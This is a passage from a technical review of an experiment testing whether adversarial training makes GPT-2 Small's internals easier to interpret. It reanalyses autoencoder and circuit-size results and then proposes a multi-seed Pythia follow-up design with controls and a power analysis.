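Elimadi trained three sparse autoencoders per model on the activations of layer 8, each from a different seed. The average error was 1.1601 for the standard model and 1.1293 for the robust one, a difference of 2.65%. This is 14 times the larger of the two standard deviations across seeds, so noise in autoencoder training can't explain it, but a greater concentration of variance in a few dimensions could.

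The next measurement was the number of autoencoder features active during a task. On the indirect object task, a feature counted if it was active at any of the three name positions or at the last token, on any original or corrupted prompt. With the first seed, the standard model had 1,612 such features and the robust model had 1,196. Across all three seeds, the robust model had between 25% and 27% fewer than the standard one.

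This criterion is loose, because a feature that is active on one prompt counts as much as one that is active on all of them. Elimadi therefore also used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the answer, and counted how many features accounted for 90% of the total effect. The count was 343 for the standard model and 276 for the robust model, or 21% and 23% of their active features. The robust model has fewer active features, but its answer depends on at least as large a share of them.

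Switching features off gave a less clear result. Elimadi switched off each of the 100 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The median change was about the same in both models. On the indirect object task, the average change was smaller in the robust model for two of the autoencoder seeds and larger for the third. These results are not good evidence that individual features have larger or smaller effects on predictions in a robust model.

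The dose series is more informative. Across the seven models, the average number of active features falls with each increase in measured robustness, from 1,601 to 1,182, while the rate at which variance decays across dimensions (α-ReQ) rises each time, from 0.923 to 0.987. The weakest attack produced almost 80% of the total fall in autoencoder error but only 28% of the fall in active features, so the number of active features looks much more like a graded response to the attacks than the error does.

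But the Greater-Than score falls alongside it, so a loss of ability could explain the trend as well.

The fall in active features matches the direction Bereska and colleagues would predict for a small model with little spare capacity. However, it isn't the same as a fall in their measure, the number of effective features, because Elimadi counted features on one narrow task and ignored how strongly they were active. The autoencoders from this experiment would be enough to calculate that measure too.

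### The published circuit sizes

Elimadi ran EAP-IG on 200 prompts and measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes. Half of the prompts mention the right name first, and half mention it second. The table shows the smallest tested size that reached each level of faithfulness. It also includes a second pair of models, trained in the same way but on FineWeb instead of OpenWebText.

| Faithfulness | Standard, OpenWebText | Robust, OpenWebText | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
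|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard model trained on OpenWebText had the smaller circuit because its strongest connections account for more of the behaviour. The last few per cent, however, seem to be spread over thousands of weak connections.

The feature results for the FineWeb pair were also consistent with those for the main pair. The robust model had 1.1% lower autoencoder error and 27% fewer active features than its standard counterpart.

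It is less clear whether the other robust models also have smaller circuits. According to Elimadi's abstract, the advantage at high faithfulness holds for every robust model that passed both gates. But according to the results section, circuit sizes at 90% and 95% faithfulness were not computed for those models, and the claim in the conclusion covers only the main pair. At 85% faithfulness, five of the six robust models trained on OpenWebText needed 1,000 connections, the same as the standard model, and the least robust one needed 2,000.

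The protocol in the appendix defines circuit size as the smallest tested size that reaches 85%, and by that definition the main result is a tie. There are differences at 90% and 95%, but it is safer to treat them as exploratory until someone repeats the experiment with the threshold fixed in advance.

### From an eightfold gap to a twofold one

The largest published difference is at the 95% faithfulness threshold, where the standard model needs eight times as many connections as the robust one. This figure depends on counting the first circuit size that reaches the threshold. The robust model's faithfulness is 0.97 at 2,000 connections but falls back below the threshold, to 0.92, at 4,000.

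Wu and colleagues encountered the same problem in a more extreme form. For one prompt, a circuit's error was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 when they added more. They proposed a stricter measure, which they call pessimistic unfaithfulness:

$$\bar U(m)=\max_{m\le \hat m\le |E|}\;\lvert 1-F(\hat m)\rvert$$

Here $F(\hat m)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with $\hat m$ connections, and $|E|$ is the number of connections in the whole model. The error assigned to size $m$ is the largest error of any circuit with at least $m$ connections. In practice, researchers take the maximum over the sizes they tested.

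Under this rule, a size counts as reaching 95% only if faithfulness also stays above 0.95 at every larger size. The standard model still needs 16,000 connections, but the robust model now needs 8,000, so the gap is twofold.

The existence of a 2,000-connection circuit with a faithfulness of 0.97 does not by itself justify the original count, because a high score can come from omissions that cancel. Suppose a circuit leaves out helpful connections worth 0.13 of the behaviour and harmful ones worth 0.10. Its faithfulness is 0.97, although it is missing much more than 3% of the mechanism. Adding harmful connections worth 0.05 then lowers the score to 0.92, even though the circuit is more complete. EAP-IG ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores, so it includes harmful ones too. Testing the 2,000-connection circuit on new prompts would show whether its score is stable, but a circuit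 with a stable score could still have omissions that cancel.

The spacing of the tested sizes adds more uncertainty. Above 512, each size is about twice the one before, so a count of 4,000 means that 4,000 connections were enough and 2,000 were not. If faithfulness changes steadily between tested sizes, the true ratios could lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Rule, OpenWebText pair | Standard | Robust | Published or recomputed ratio | Range the spacing allows |
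|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reaches 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| First reaches 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| First reaches 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| Stays above 95% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

The drop does not affect the fourfold difference at 90%, since 0.92 is still above the threshold. However, the difference is sensitive to the choice of threshold, because the standard model with 2,000 connections falls short of 0.90 by about 0.01. At 88%, it would need at most 2,000 connections, and the gap would be at most twofold.

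A miss of 0.01 may also be within the noise. Suppose the difference between the circuit's lead and the full model's lead varies by 1 logit from prompt to prompt, and the leads on original and corrupted prompts differ by 8. Averaged over 200 prompts, the standard error of the faithfulness score would be:

$$\frac{1}{8\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.009$$

### An oddity in the scale

The smallest circuits in Elimadi's raw data give reason to question the faithfulness scores. A circuit of one connection should have a faithfulness near zero, because almost everything in the model still carries values from the corrupted prompt. It does on the Greater-Than task, but on the indirect object task, circuits of one, two and four connections all score −0.97 in the standard model and −0.98 in the robust one.

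Elimadi suggests that negative scores come from including harmful connections. That may be true of some of the intermediate sizes, but a single connection is unlikely to lower the score so much, and adding three more would probably change it at least slightly.

A simpler explanation is that the calculation divided the circuit's lead by the full model's lead without first subtracting the lead on the corrupted prompt. Swapping the names turns a lead of 4 into a lead of about −4, and dividing one by the other gives about −1. If this is what happened, a published score $F$ for the standard model corresponds to the following value on the usual scale:

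$$F_{\text{usual}}=\frac{F+0.97}{1+0.97}$$

The published 85%, 90% and 95% would then be about 92%, 95% and 97.5%. The comparison would still hold because the two models' starting values are nearly equal. But the models would tie at 92% faithfulness, a stricter threshold than the 80% or 85% most circuit studies use, and the robust model's advantage would appear only in the last few per cent of the behaviour. Checking this requires the original code or the raw leads.

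### How much the counts could vary by chance

Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model on one fixed set of prompts and acknowledges that this leaves the variation unmeasured. Méloux and colleagues give some idea of its size. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects from a single gradient instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. EAP-IG uses several gradients, so its estimates may be less noisy.

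If the standard deviation of a connection's score equals its mean, averaging over 200 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 7% in that mean. This hardly matters for the strongest connections, but many connections near the cut-off probably have similar scores, and a new set of prompts could change their order. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts.

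At 95%, the standard model trained on OpenWebText needs 16,000 connections and the standard model trained on FineWeb needs 8,000. Neither was trained adversarially, yet their circuits differ in size by as much as the recomputed gap between the standard and robust models. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits also change during ordinary training, so one final checkpoint per model is weak evidence for a twofold difference. Measuring circuit size at Elimadi's saved intermediate checkpoints would require no new training.

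The search method may matter just as much. *ACDC*, an older method, removes connections based on the measured effects of interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, on another task, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC to reach similar faithfulness. If EAP-IG overestimates circuit size more in the standard model than in the smoother robust one, that alone could explain a twofold gap and perhaps a fourfold one.

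Elimadi tried two other tests, but neither independently supports the difference. A second gradient method, EAP-GP, performed worse than EAP-IG, and its implementation included an approximation that nobody has checked against the original. A search for backup components produced sets of 10 to 14 components per model, but their faithfulness stayed far below 85% in both.

### Measurements that are missing

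The appendix lists several limits: one base model, one type of adversarial training, one layer for the autoencoders and one circuit search per model. It omits some of the most important gaps.

**Clean loss.** Elimadi reports how much the attacks raise each model's loss but does not report the loss on ordinary text. The fall in the Greater-Than score suggests that the robust models may also predict ordinary text less well.

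**Logit margins.** There are no figures for how strongly each model prefers the right name, so the match in competence rests on accuracy alone.

**Model seeds.** Every language model used the same seed. The six comparisons between robust and standard models on OpenWebText aren't independent replications, because they all use the same standard model and any peculiarity of that model would affect them all. The FineWeb pair only partly addresses this problem. The small error bars on the autoencoder scores reflect variation between passages of text and between autoencoders, not between language model seeds.

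The experiment included no model trained with random noise added to its embeddings, so the results don't separate the effect of adversarial shifts from that of small shifts in general.

Neither people nor language models tried to label the features or predict when they would be active. A robust model with fewer active features could have features that are clearer, broader and vaguer, or about as clear as before.

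### What the experiment supports

The best-supported conclusion is that continued training against embedding attacks changed how GPT-2 Small represents text at layer 8. Compared with a standard model trained from the same starting weights on the same text, the robust model had activations that were easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct and that involved fewer features on the tasks tested. Both differences appeared on two text collections, and the number of active features fell steadily as robustness rose.

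The robust models were easier to decompose even where their circuits were no smaller, so an autoencoder score cannot replace measuring circuits.

It is reasonable to hypothesize that robust models need fewer connections at high faithfulness. The effect went in the same direction in both pairs of models, but its size depends heavily on the counting rule and the spacing of the tested sizes. The effect's practical value is also doubtful, because even the robust model's 2,000 connections are too many to follow by hand.

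It is still unclear whether the attacks caused these changes, because random shifts or a loss of ability might have produced similar ones. The experiment also cannot show whether people would understand the robust model better, or what would happen if the attacks began at the start of pretraining.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. Elimadi could gather much of the missing evidence from the existing checkpoints by measuring clean loss and logit margins, repeating the circuit search on resampled prompts, testing more circuit sizes and having people judge the features. Only the noise-trained models and the additional seeds would need new training runs.

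## A design that could answer the question

Elimadi compared one standard model with robust models that shared its starting point. A stronger experiment would repeat the comparison from ten starting points, add arms that separate the effects of the attacks from their side effects, and include a training method that already simplifies circuits. The training would cost about $600 at the prices assumed earlier.

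### Fixing the plan in advance

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) already provides the ten starting points. It includes ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and the runs differ in their starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled. The 160-million version is close to GPT-2 Small in size, and Tigges and colleagues found that a model of this kind can do the name task. This version also uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to score predictions, which makes rescaled embeddings easier to handle than in GPT-2.

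Each starting model forms a block. The experimenter copies the model once per arm and continues training the copies on a billion tokens of text, following the matching rules given earlier.

The main claim should be narrow: continued training against embedding attacks makes the circuit for the name task smaller. Circuits suit the main measure because a positive control for them exists. The main measure is the number of times the circuit halves:

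$$D=\log_2\frac{K_{\text{standard}}}{K_{\text{robust}}}$$

$K$ is the smallest number of connections at which faithfulness reaches 90% and stays there at every larger size tested. $D$ is 1 if the robust model needs half as many connections and 2 if it needs a quarter as many. Testing about 50 sizes, each 19% larger than the last, would keep the error from the gaps between sizes small. The search should rank connections by measured effects rather than gradients, and it should corrupt prompts using a third name.

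A sensible smallest effect of interest is $D=1$, because Elimadi's two standard models, trained on different text, already differed by a factor of two at 95% faithfulness. A smaller reduction would also be of little help to a reader who faces thousands of connections.

Exclusion rules should apply to whole blocks. Before any further training, the experimenter drops starting models that choose the right name on less than 90% of prompts or whose loss jumped during pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their 50 runs, both at the largest size, and only those two had loss jumps. After training, a block counts in the main analysis only if the stronger attacks described earlier raise the robust model's loss by at most half as much as they raise the standard model's. Because this rule depends on how training turned out, the report should also give the result for all blocks.

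The plan also needs a rule for interpreting the result. If the 95% confidence interval for the average $D$ lies above zero and the estimate is at least 1, the result supports the claim. If the whole interval lies between −1 and 1, the experiment rules out a halving, even if it finds a smaller effect. Any other result is inconclusive, unless the interval lies below zero, which is evidence that circuits grew. The experimenter compares the robust models with the noise-trained ones only if the robust models first beat the standard ones. This avoids the need to correct for running two tests.

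So that a reviewer can check all this, the group should publish the plan and analysis code before training the robust models. Afterwards, it should publish a table with one row per trained model, including any it excluded.

### The arms

| Arm | Training after the shared starting point | Question it answers | Cost for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 billion tokens of ordinary text | What does further training do by itself? | 27 dollars |
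| Standard, repeated | The same text in a new order | How much do results vary when nothing important changes? | 27 dollars |
| Adversarial | Ten-step attacks on the embeddings | Do attacks change the measures? | 231 dollars |
| Random noise | Random shifts that raise the loss as much as the attack | Does the direction of the shifts matter? | 53 dollars |
| Compute-matched standard | 8.7 billion tokens of ordinary text | Would more text have helped as much? | 231 dollars |
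| Sparse attention | A penalty on links between tokens | Can the measures detect a simpler model? | 36 dollars |
| Random weights | None | Do autoencoder scores reflect anything learned? | Nothing |

The random-weight models are the standard and adversarial models with their weights randomised. They cannot do the name task, so they have no circuit to measure and serve only as a negative control for autoencoder scores.

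Circuit searches and three autoencoders per trained model should add less than 500 dollars. Paying readers would be the largest expense. The 2,520 judgements budgeted earlier for one language model cost about 530 dollars, and spreading them over the ten models of an arm would cost the same. Judgements for all four arms (standard, adversarial, noise and sparse-attention) would therefore cost about 2,100 dollars.

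### A positive control

If the search finds no smaller circuits in the robust models than in the standard ones, either adversarial training does not shrink circuits or the search cannot detect smaller ones. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations only by running the same search on models known to be simpler.

The best-known candidate comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed as many parts as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15 on each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model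 with a similar pretraining loss.

Some of that difference may be automatic, since Gao and colleagues counted nonzero weights and a sparse model has few. Their method also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same ability, so it is impractical as an arm of this experiment. Their released models are still useful for testing the search code.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, offer a cheaper control that starts from a finished model. They gave every link between two tokens in an attention layer a gate that is either open or closed, then trained the model to solve:

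$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le\tau$$

Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $L$ is the loss on ordinary text, and $\tau$ is a target close to the original model's loss. Training puts more weight on closing gates when $L$ falls below $\tau$, and more on prediction when $L$ rises above it.

In GPT-2 Small, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Draye and colleagues needed 9 attention heads instead of 61 to explain 90% of the model's behaviour when copying a letter sequence. Across their main tasks, including the name and Greater-Than tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

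The reduction in heads is the better guide, because closing gates removes most links before the search for a circuit begins. Neither figure counts connections between components, as $D$ does. The group should therefore train the sparse-attention arm first and calculate $D$ for it. If the circuits don't shrink by at least half, the group needs to change the measure before looking at the robust models.

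A very strong control would be too easy to detect, since a search that finds a 50-fold reduction could still miss a twofold one. Models with different loss targets, or checkpoints from earlier in training, would have more open gates and probably smaller reductions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a similar series, training models at five levels of weight sparsity with three seeds.

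The search also needs a negative control, because pruning can find a circuit even for a nonsense task. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, repeated Gao's experiment on small models trained on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit for one such task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed only about 30 nodes to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a sensible task.

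Pruned circuits also failed on new prompts. One model was pruned 100 times for a version of the name task, using only prompts that paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average. Ranking connections by their measured effects is less prone to this kind of error than training a mask, but the protocol should still include a nonsense task and score every circuit on templates that the search did not use.

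Labels need their own positive control. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained small story models in which only eight of 8,192 neurons per layer can be active on each token. Automated labels scored 0.866 for these neurons and 0.605 for those in an ordinary model with the same loss, while guessing would score 0.5. The readers and model judges in the main experiment should be able to tell these two models apart. For individual weights, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) used a language model to write a rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse story model and 1.5% in its dense counterpart.

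### Why more features cannot replace more models

Adversarial training acts on a whole language model, so each trained model counts as one independent observation. Its thousands of features all come from the same training run, so measuring more of them reveals little about what another run would produce.

Suppose an arm has $m$ language models, $s$ autoencoders per model and $e$ evaluations per autoencoder. The variance of the arm's average score is:

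$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar M)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{SAE}}}{ms}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{mse}$$

Only $m$ appears in every denominator. More autoencoders reduce the last two terms and more evaluations reduce only the last.

Suppose readers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between language models and 2 points between autoencoders for the same model. Suppose also that each evaluation tests 100 features and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points.

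| Models per arm | Autoencoders per model | Evaluations per autoencoder | Features tested per arm | Standard error of the difference between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 30,000 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.9 points |

With these numbers, 1,000 features from ten models give a more precise comparison than 30,000 from one model. An analyst who treated the 10,000 features in the top row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7. A 4-point difference would then equal 5.7 standard errors and look like overwhelming evidence, when it is actually only 0.8 standard errors.

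Elimadi's autoencoder errors may have this problem. Two robust models with nearly the same susceptibility had errors that differed by 0.019. If that gap came only from randomness in training the language models, the standard deviation between models would be about $0.019/\sqrt2\approx0.013$, and the difference between any two models would have a standard error of 0.019. The main difference of 0.027 would then be only 1.4 standard errors. But one gap gives only a very rough estimate, and the two models had different attack settings, so the true noise could be much smaller. Only more training runs can show how large it is.

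### How much language models vary between seeds

Average loss usually varies little between seeds. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046 across five seeds of a model with 5.5 million weights. More detailed measures vary more. In the Pythia runs, models of the same size had similar average accuracy, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across seeds, even when the order of the text stayed the same.

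Small effects can change sign from one seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three seeds per method, and the effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Researchers who trained only one pair of models could have found a positive or a negative effect.

None of these figures measures how much circuit size varies, so the protocol includes a repeated standard arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds to measure how much the results vary when nothing else changes. The variation between runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. Here, the group could estimate the noise in $D$ from the ten pairs of standard models for 54 dollars, before paying for any attacks.

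### How many starting models are enough

The number of blocks depends on the standard deviation of $D$ between blocks, $s_D$. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the base-2 logarithm of a model's circuit size varies by 0.5 from run to run, beyond what its block shares, and that the choice of prompts adds 0.25. Since $D$ is a difference between two models:

$$s_D=\sqrt{2\,(0.5^2+0.25^2)}\approx0.8$$

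Repeating the search on 100 fresh sets of prompts would lower this only to about 0.7, because most of the variation comes from training.

To detect a true effect of $\Delta$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a first approximation is:

$$m\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s_D^2}{\Delta^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.8^2}{1^2}\approx5$$

This is too optimistic because the experimenter also has to estimate $s_D$ from the same few blocks. A calculation with the $t$ distribution gives eight blocks. If $s_D$ were 0.5, five would be enough, and if it were 1.2, the experiment would need 14.

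Ten blocks allow for two exclusions. If all ten remain and $s_D$ is 0.8, the confidence interval extends 0.57 on either side of the average. An estimate of zero would then be informative because it would rule out any difference larger than about 1.5-fold. If $s_D$ is 1.2, an experiment with ten blocks can reliably detect a 2.3-fold difference but not a twofold one. Extra runs from the same starting models would help only a little because they are not fully independent.

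### Planting features in an artificial language

The Pythia experiment cannot show which features a robust model loses, because nobody has a complete list of the features in English text. A complete list is possible for an artificial language. Elimadi's toy experiment included both robust and non-robust features, but the non-robust ones were 30 times weaker, so a model could drop them with almost no effect on its performance. A better test would make both kinds equally useful.

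Suppose the language has 60 hidden yes-or-no properties. Each sentence expresses six of them, using five words for each, and ends with a question about one of the six. Every word that expresses a property has a "yes" form and a "no" form, and the attacker may switch up to two words in a sentence to their other form.

For 30 robust properties, all five words indicate the right answer, so a majority still do after any attack. For 30 fragile properties, one word indicates the answer and the other four are fillers, so switching that one word reverses the evidence. Both kinds predict the answer perfectly on unaltered text, appear equally often and count equally in the loss, which is computed only on the answer.

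Robustness must also vary independently of how abstract a feature is. Half the properties of each kind should always be expressed by the same word, and the other half by any of 20 synonyms. If adversarial training removes fragile properties whether they depend on one word or 20, it selects for robustness. If it mostly removes properties expressed through synonyms, the remaining features will be easier to label partly because they are simpler.

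The language also allows an exact prediction. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer suggested by a fragile word, and $\alpha$ the weight on attacked text. The attack always reverses the word, so the model's loss is:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p-\alpha\log(1-p)$$

For $\alpha$ up to 0.5, this is lowest at $p=1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the model should answer at random and has no reason to represent the property. With $\alpha=0.2$, it should still represent the property but be only 80% confident in its answer. If trained models don't behave this way, the attack or the training has gone wrong.

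Each 30-word sentence has only 466 versions with up to two switches, so the experimenter can test all of them and measure the worst case exactly, which rules out gradient masking. The experimenter could also train another model against small shifts to the embeddings instead, which would rarely turn one form of a word into the other. If that model keeps the fragile properties, the toy result does not extend to the attack used in the Pythia experiment.

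To score an autoencoder, the experimenter matches each property to the autoencoder direction that tracks it best and calculates F1 on new sentences, much as the synthetic benchmark in Chanin's audit does. The model may still represent a property that the autoencoder misses, which the experimenter can check by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. In Korznikov's sparse models, where the true directions are known, an autoencoder's closest directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with them. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, so it is worth training one as well.

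### Fewer features or less interference?

Experimenters can also use the artificial language to distinguish two explanations for any improvement in interpretability. A robust model may be easier to interpret because it represents fewer features or because the features it keeps overlap less. The number of features and their overlap usually change together, but experimenters can vary each separately without using any attacks.

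| Model | Properties | Width | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 32 | Standard |
| Robust | 60 | 32 | Adversarial |
| Fewer features | 30 robust ones | 16 | Standard |
| Less interference | 60 | 32 | Standard, with a penalty on overlap |
| Nothing fragile to drop | 30 robust ones | 16 | Adversarial |

Halving both the width and the number of properties keeps the pressure on features to overlap about the same. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must total at least $(n-d)/d$ on average. This minimum is 0.875 in both cases. The match is approximate because the model also has to represent words and positions, and a narrower model has less capacity in general.

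For the overlap penalty, let $v_i$ be the difference between the average activations when property $i$ is "yes" and when it is "no". Training then adds a multiple of:

$$P=\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(v_i,v_j)$$

All models should be scored on the 30 robust properties, which they all need. If the model with fewer features matches the robust model, dropping features is enough to explain the improvement. If the model with the penalty matches the robust model while still representing all 60 properties, reducing interference is enough. If both match it, either change is enough, and the robust model's feature count and overlaps show which one occurred. If the last model improves on its unattacked counterpart, the cause must be something other than dropping fragile properties.

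Models this small train in minutes, so running 20 seeds per row is practical. The results would identify mechanisms that can produce the effect, while the Pythia experiment would test whether it occurs in a model trained on real text.

### What each pattern of results would mean

In the table, "better" means the adversarial arm beats the standard arm on the corrected version of each measure. Except where noted, the adversarial arm also beats the noise arm, and the measures have detected their positive controls.

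| Gradients | Autoencoder scores | Circuits | Readers | What it would support or rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Smaller | Better | Supports the full claim for this attack and model size |
| Same | Better | Same | Same | Supports easier decomposition, but rules out using autoencoder scores as a substitute for the other measures |
| Same | Better | Smaller | Same | Supports a simpler structure that does not yet help people |
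| Better | Same | Same | Same | Suggests a smoother loss, which makes heat maps more accurate without changing the features |
| Same | Same | Same | Better | Suggests clearer individual features, unless they have only become more tied to single words |
| Any | Worse | Any | Worse | Counts against the claim and fits the idea that robust models add features |
| Better | Better | Smaller | Better, but the noise arm matches | Rules out the need for worst-case attacks |
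| Better | Better | Smaller | Better, but the compute-matched arm matches | Supports an effect of attacks, but not their extra cost |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Rules out effects of the planned size from continued training, but not from pretraining with attacks |
| Same | Same | Same | Same, and the positive controls fail | Supports no conclusion |

"Same" should mean that the confidence interval excludes the smallest effect of interest. A result whose interval includes both zero and a large benefit belongs in none of these rows.

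Gradients lack an established positive control in language models. A partial substitute is a model with deliberately misleading gradients, like the merged classifier that Wang and colleagues built. If readers do as well with its heat maps as with those from an unaltered model, the gradient test isn't measuring anything useful.

### Larger models and smaller budgets

The next step is Pythia-410M, which also has ten pretraining runs. Running all six trained arms for ten blocks would cost about $1,500, or less without the two outliers. Running the standard and adversarial arms at all five Pythia sizes would also test the capacity account, which predicts that larger models lose fewer features. The smallest models may not be able to do the name task, but they need only reasonable language ability for the autoencoder scores. Random-weight controls are necessary at every size, because Heap and colleagues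 found that label scores distinguish trained from random models less well as models get larger.

Draye's positive control should remain usable in much larger models. On OLMo, which has 7 billion weights, it left 0.44% of attention links open while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and it needed only low-rank adapters. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found it hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

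If continued training gives a null result, the group should try the two-by-two design before moving to larger models, since pretraining with attacks might still have an effect. At 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, one robust pretraining run would cost about 19,000 dollars, and eight seeds would cost about 150,000.

A group with only a few hundred dollars could use five of the Pythia-160M runs and four arms: standard, adversarial, random noise and sparse attention. Training would cost about 175 dollars and exact circuit searches at most 100 dollars. If $s_D$ is 0.8, five blocks can reliably detect a 2.6-fold reduction in circuit size, so a null result would not rule out a twofold reduction. Leaving out the readers, the autoencoders and the compute-matched arm is a better way to save money than using only one block, because a single block gives no estimate of the variation between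 training runs.
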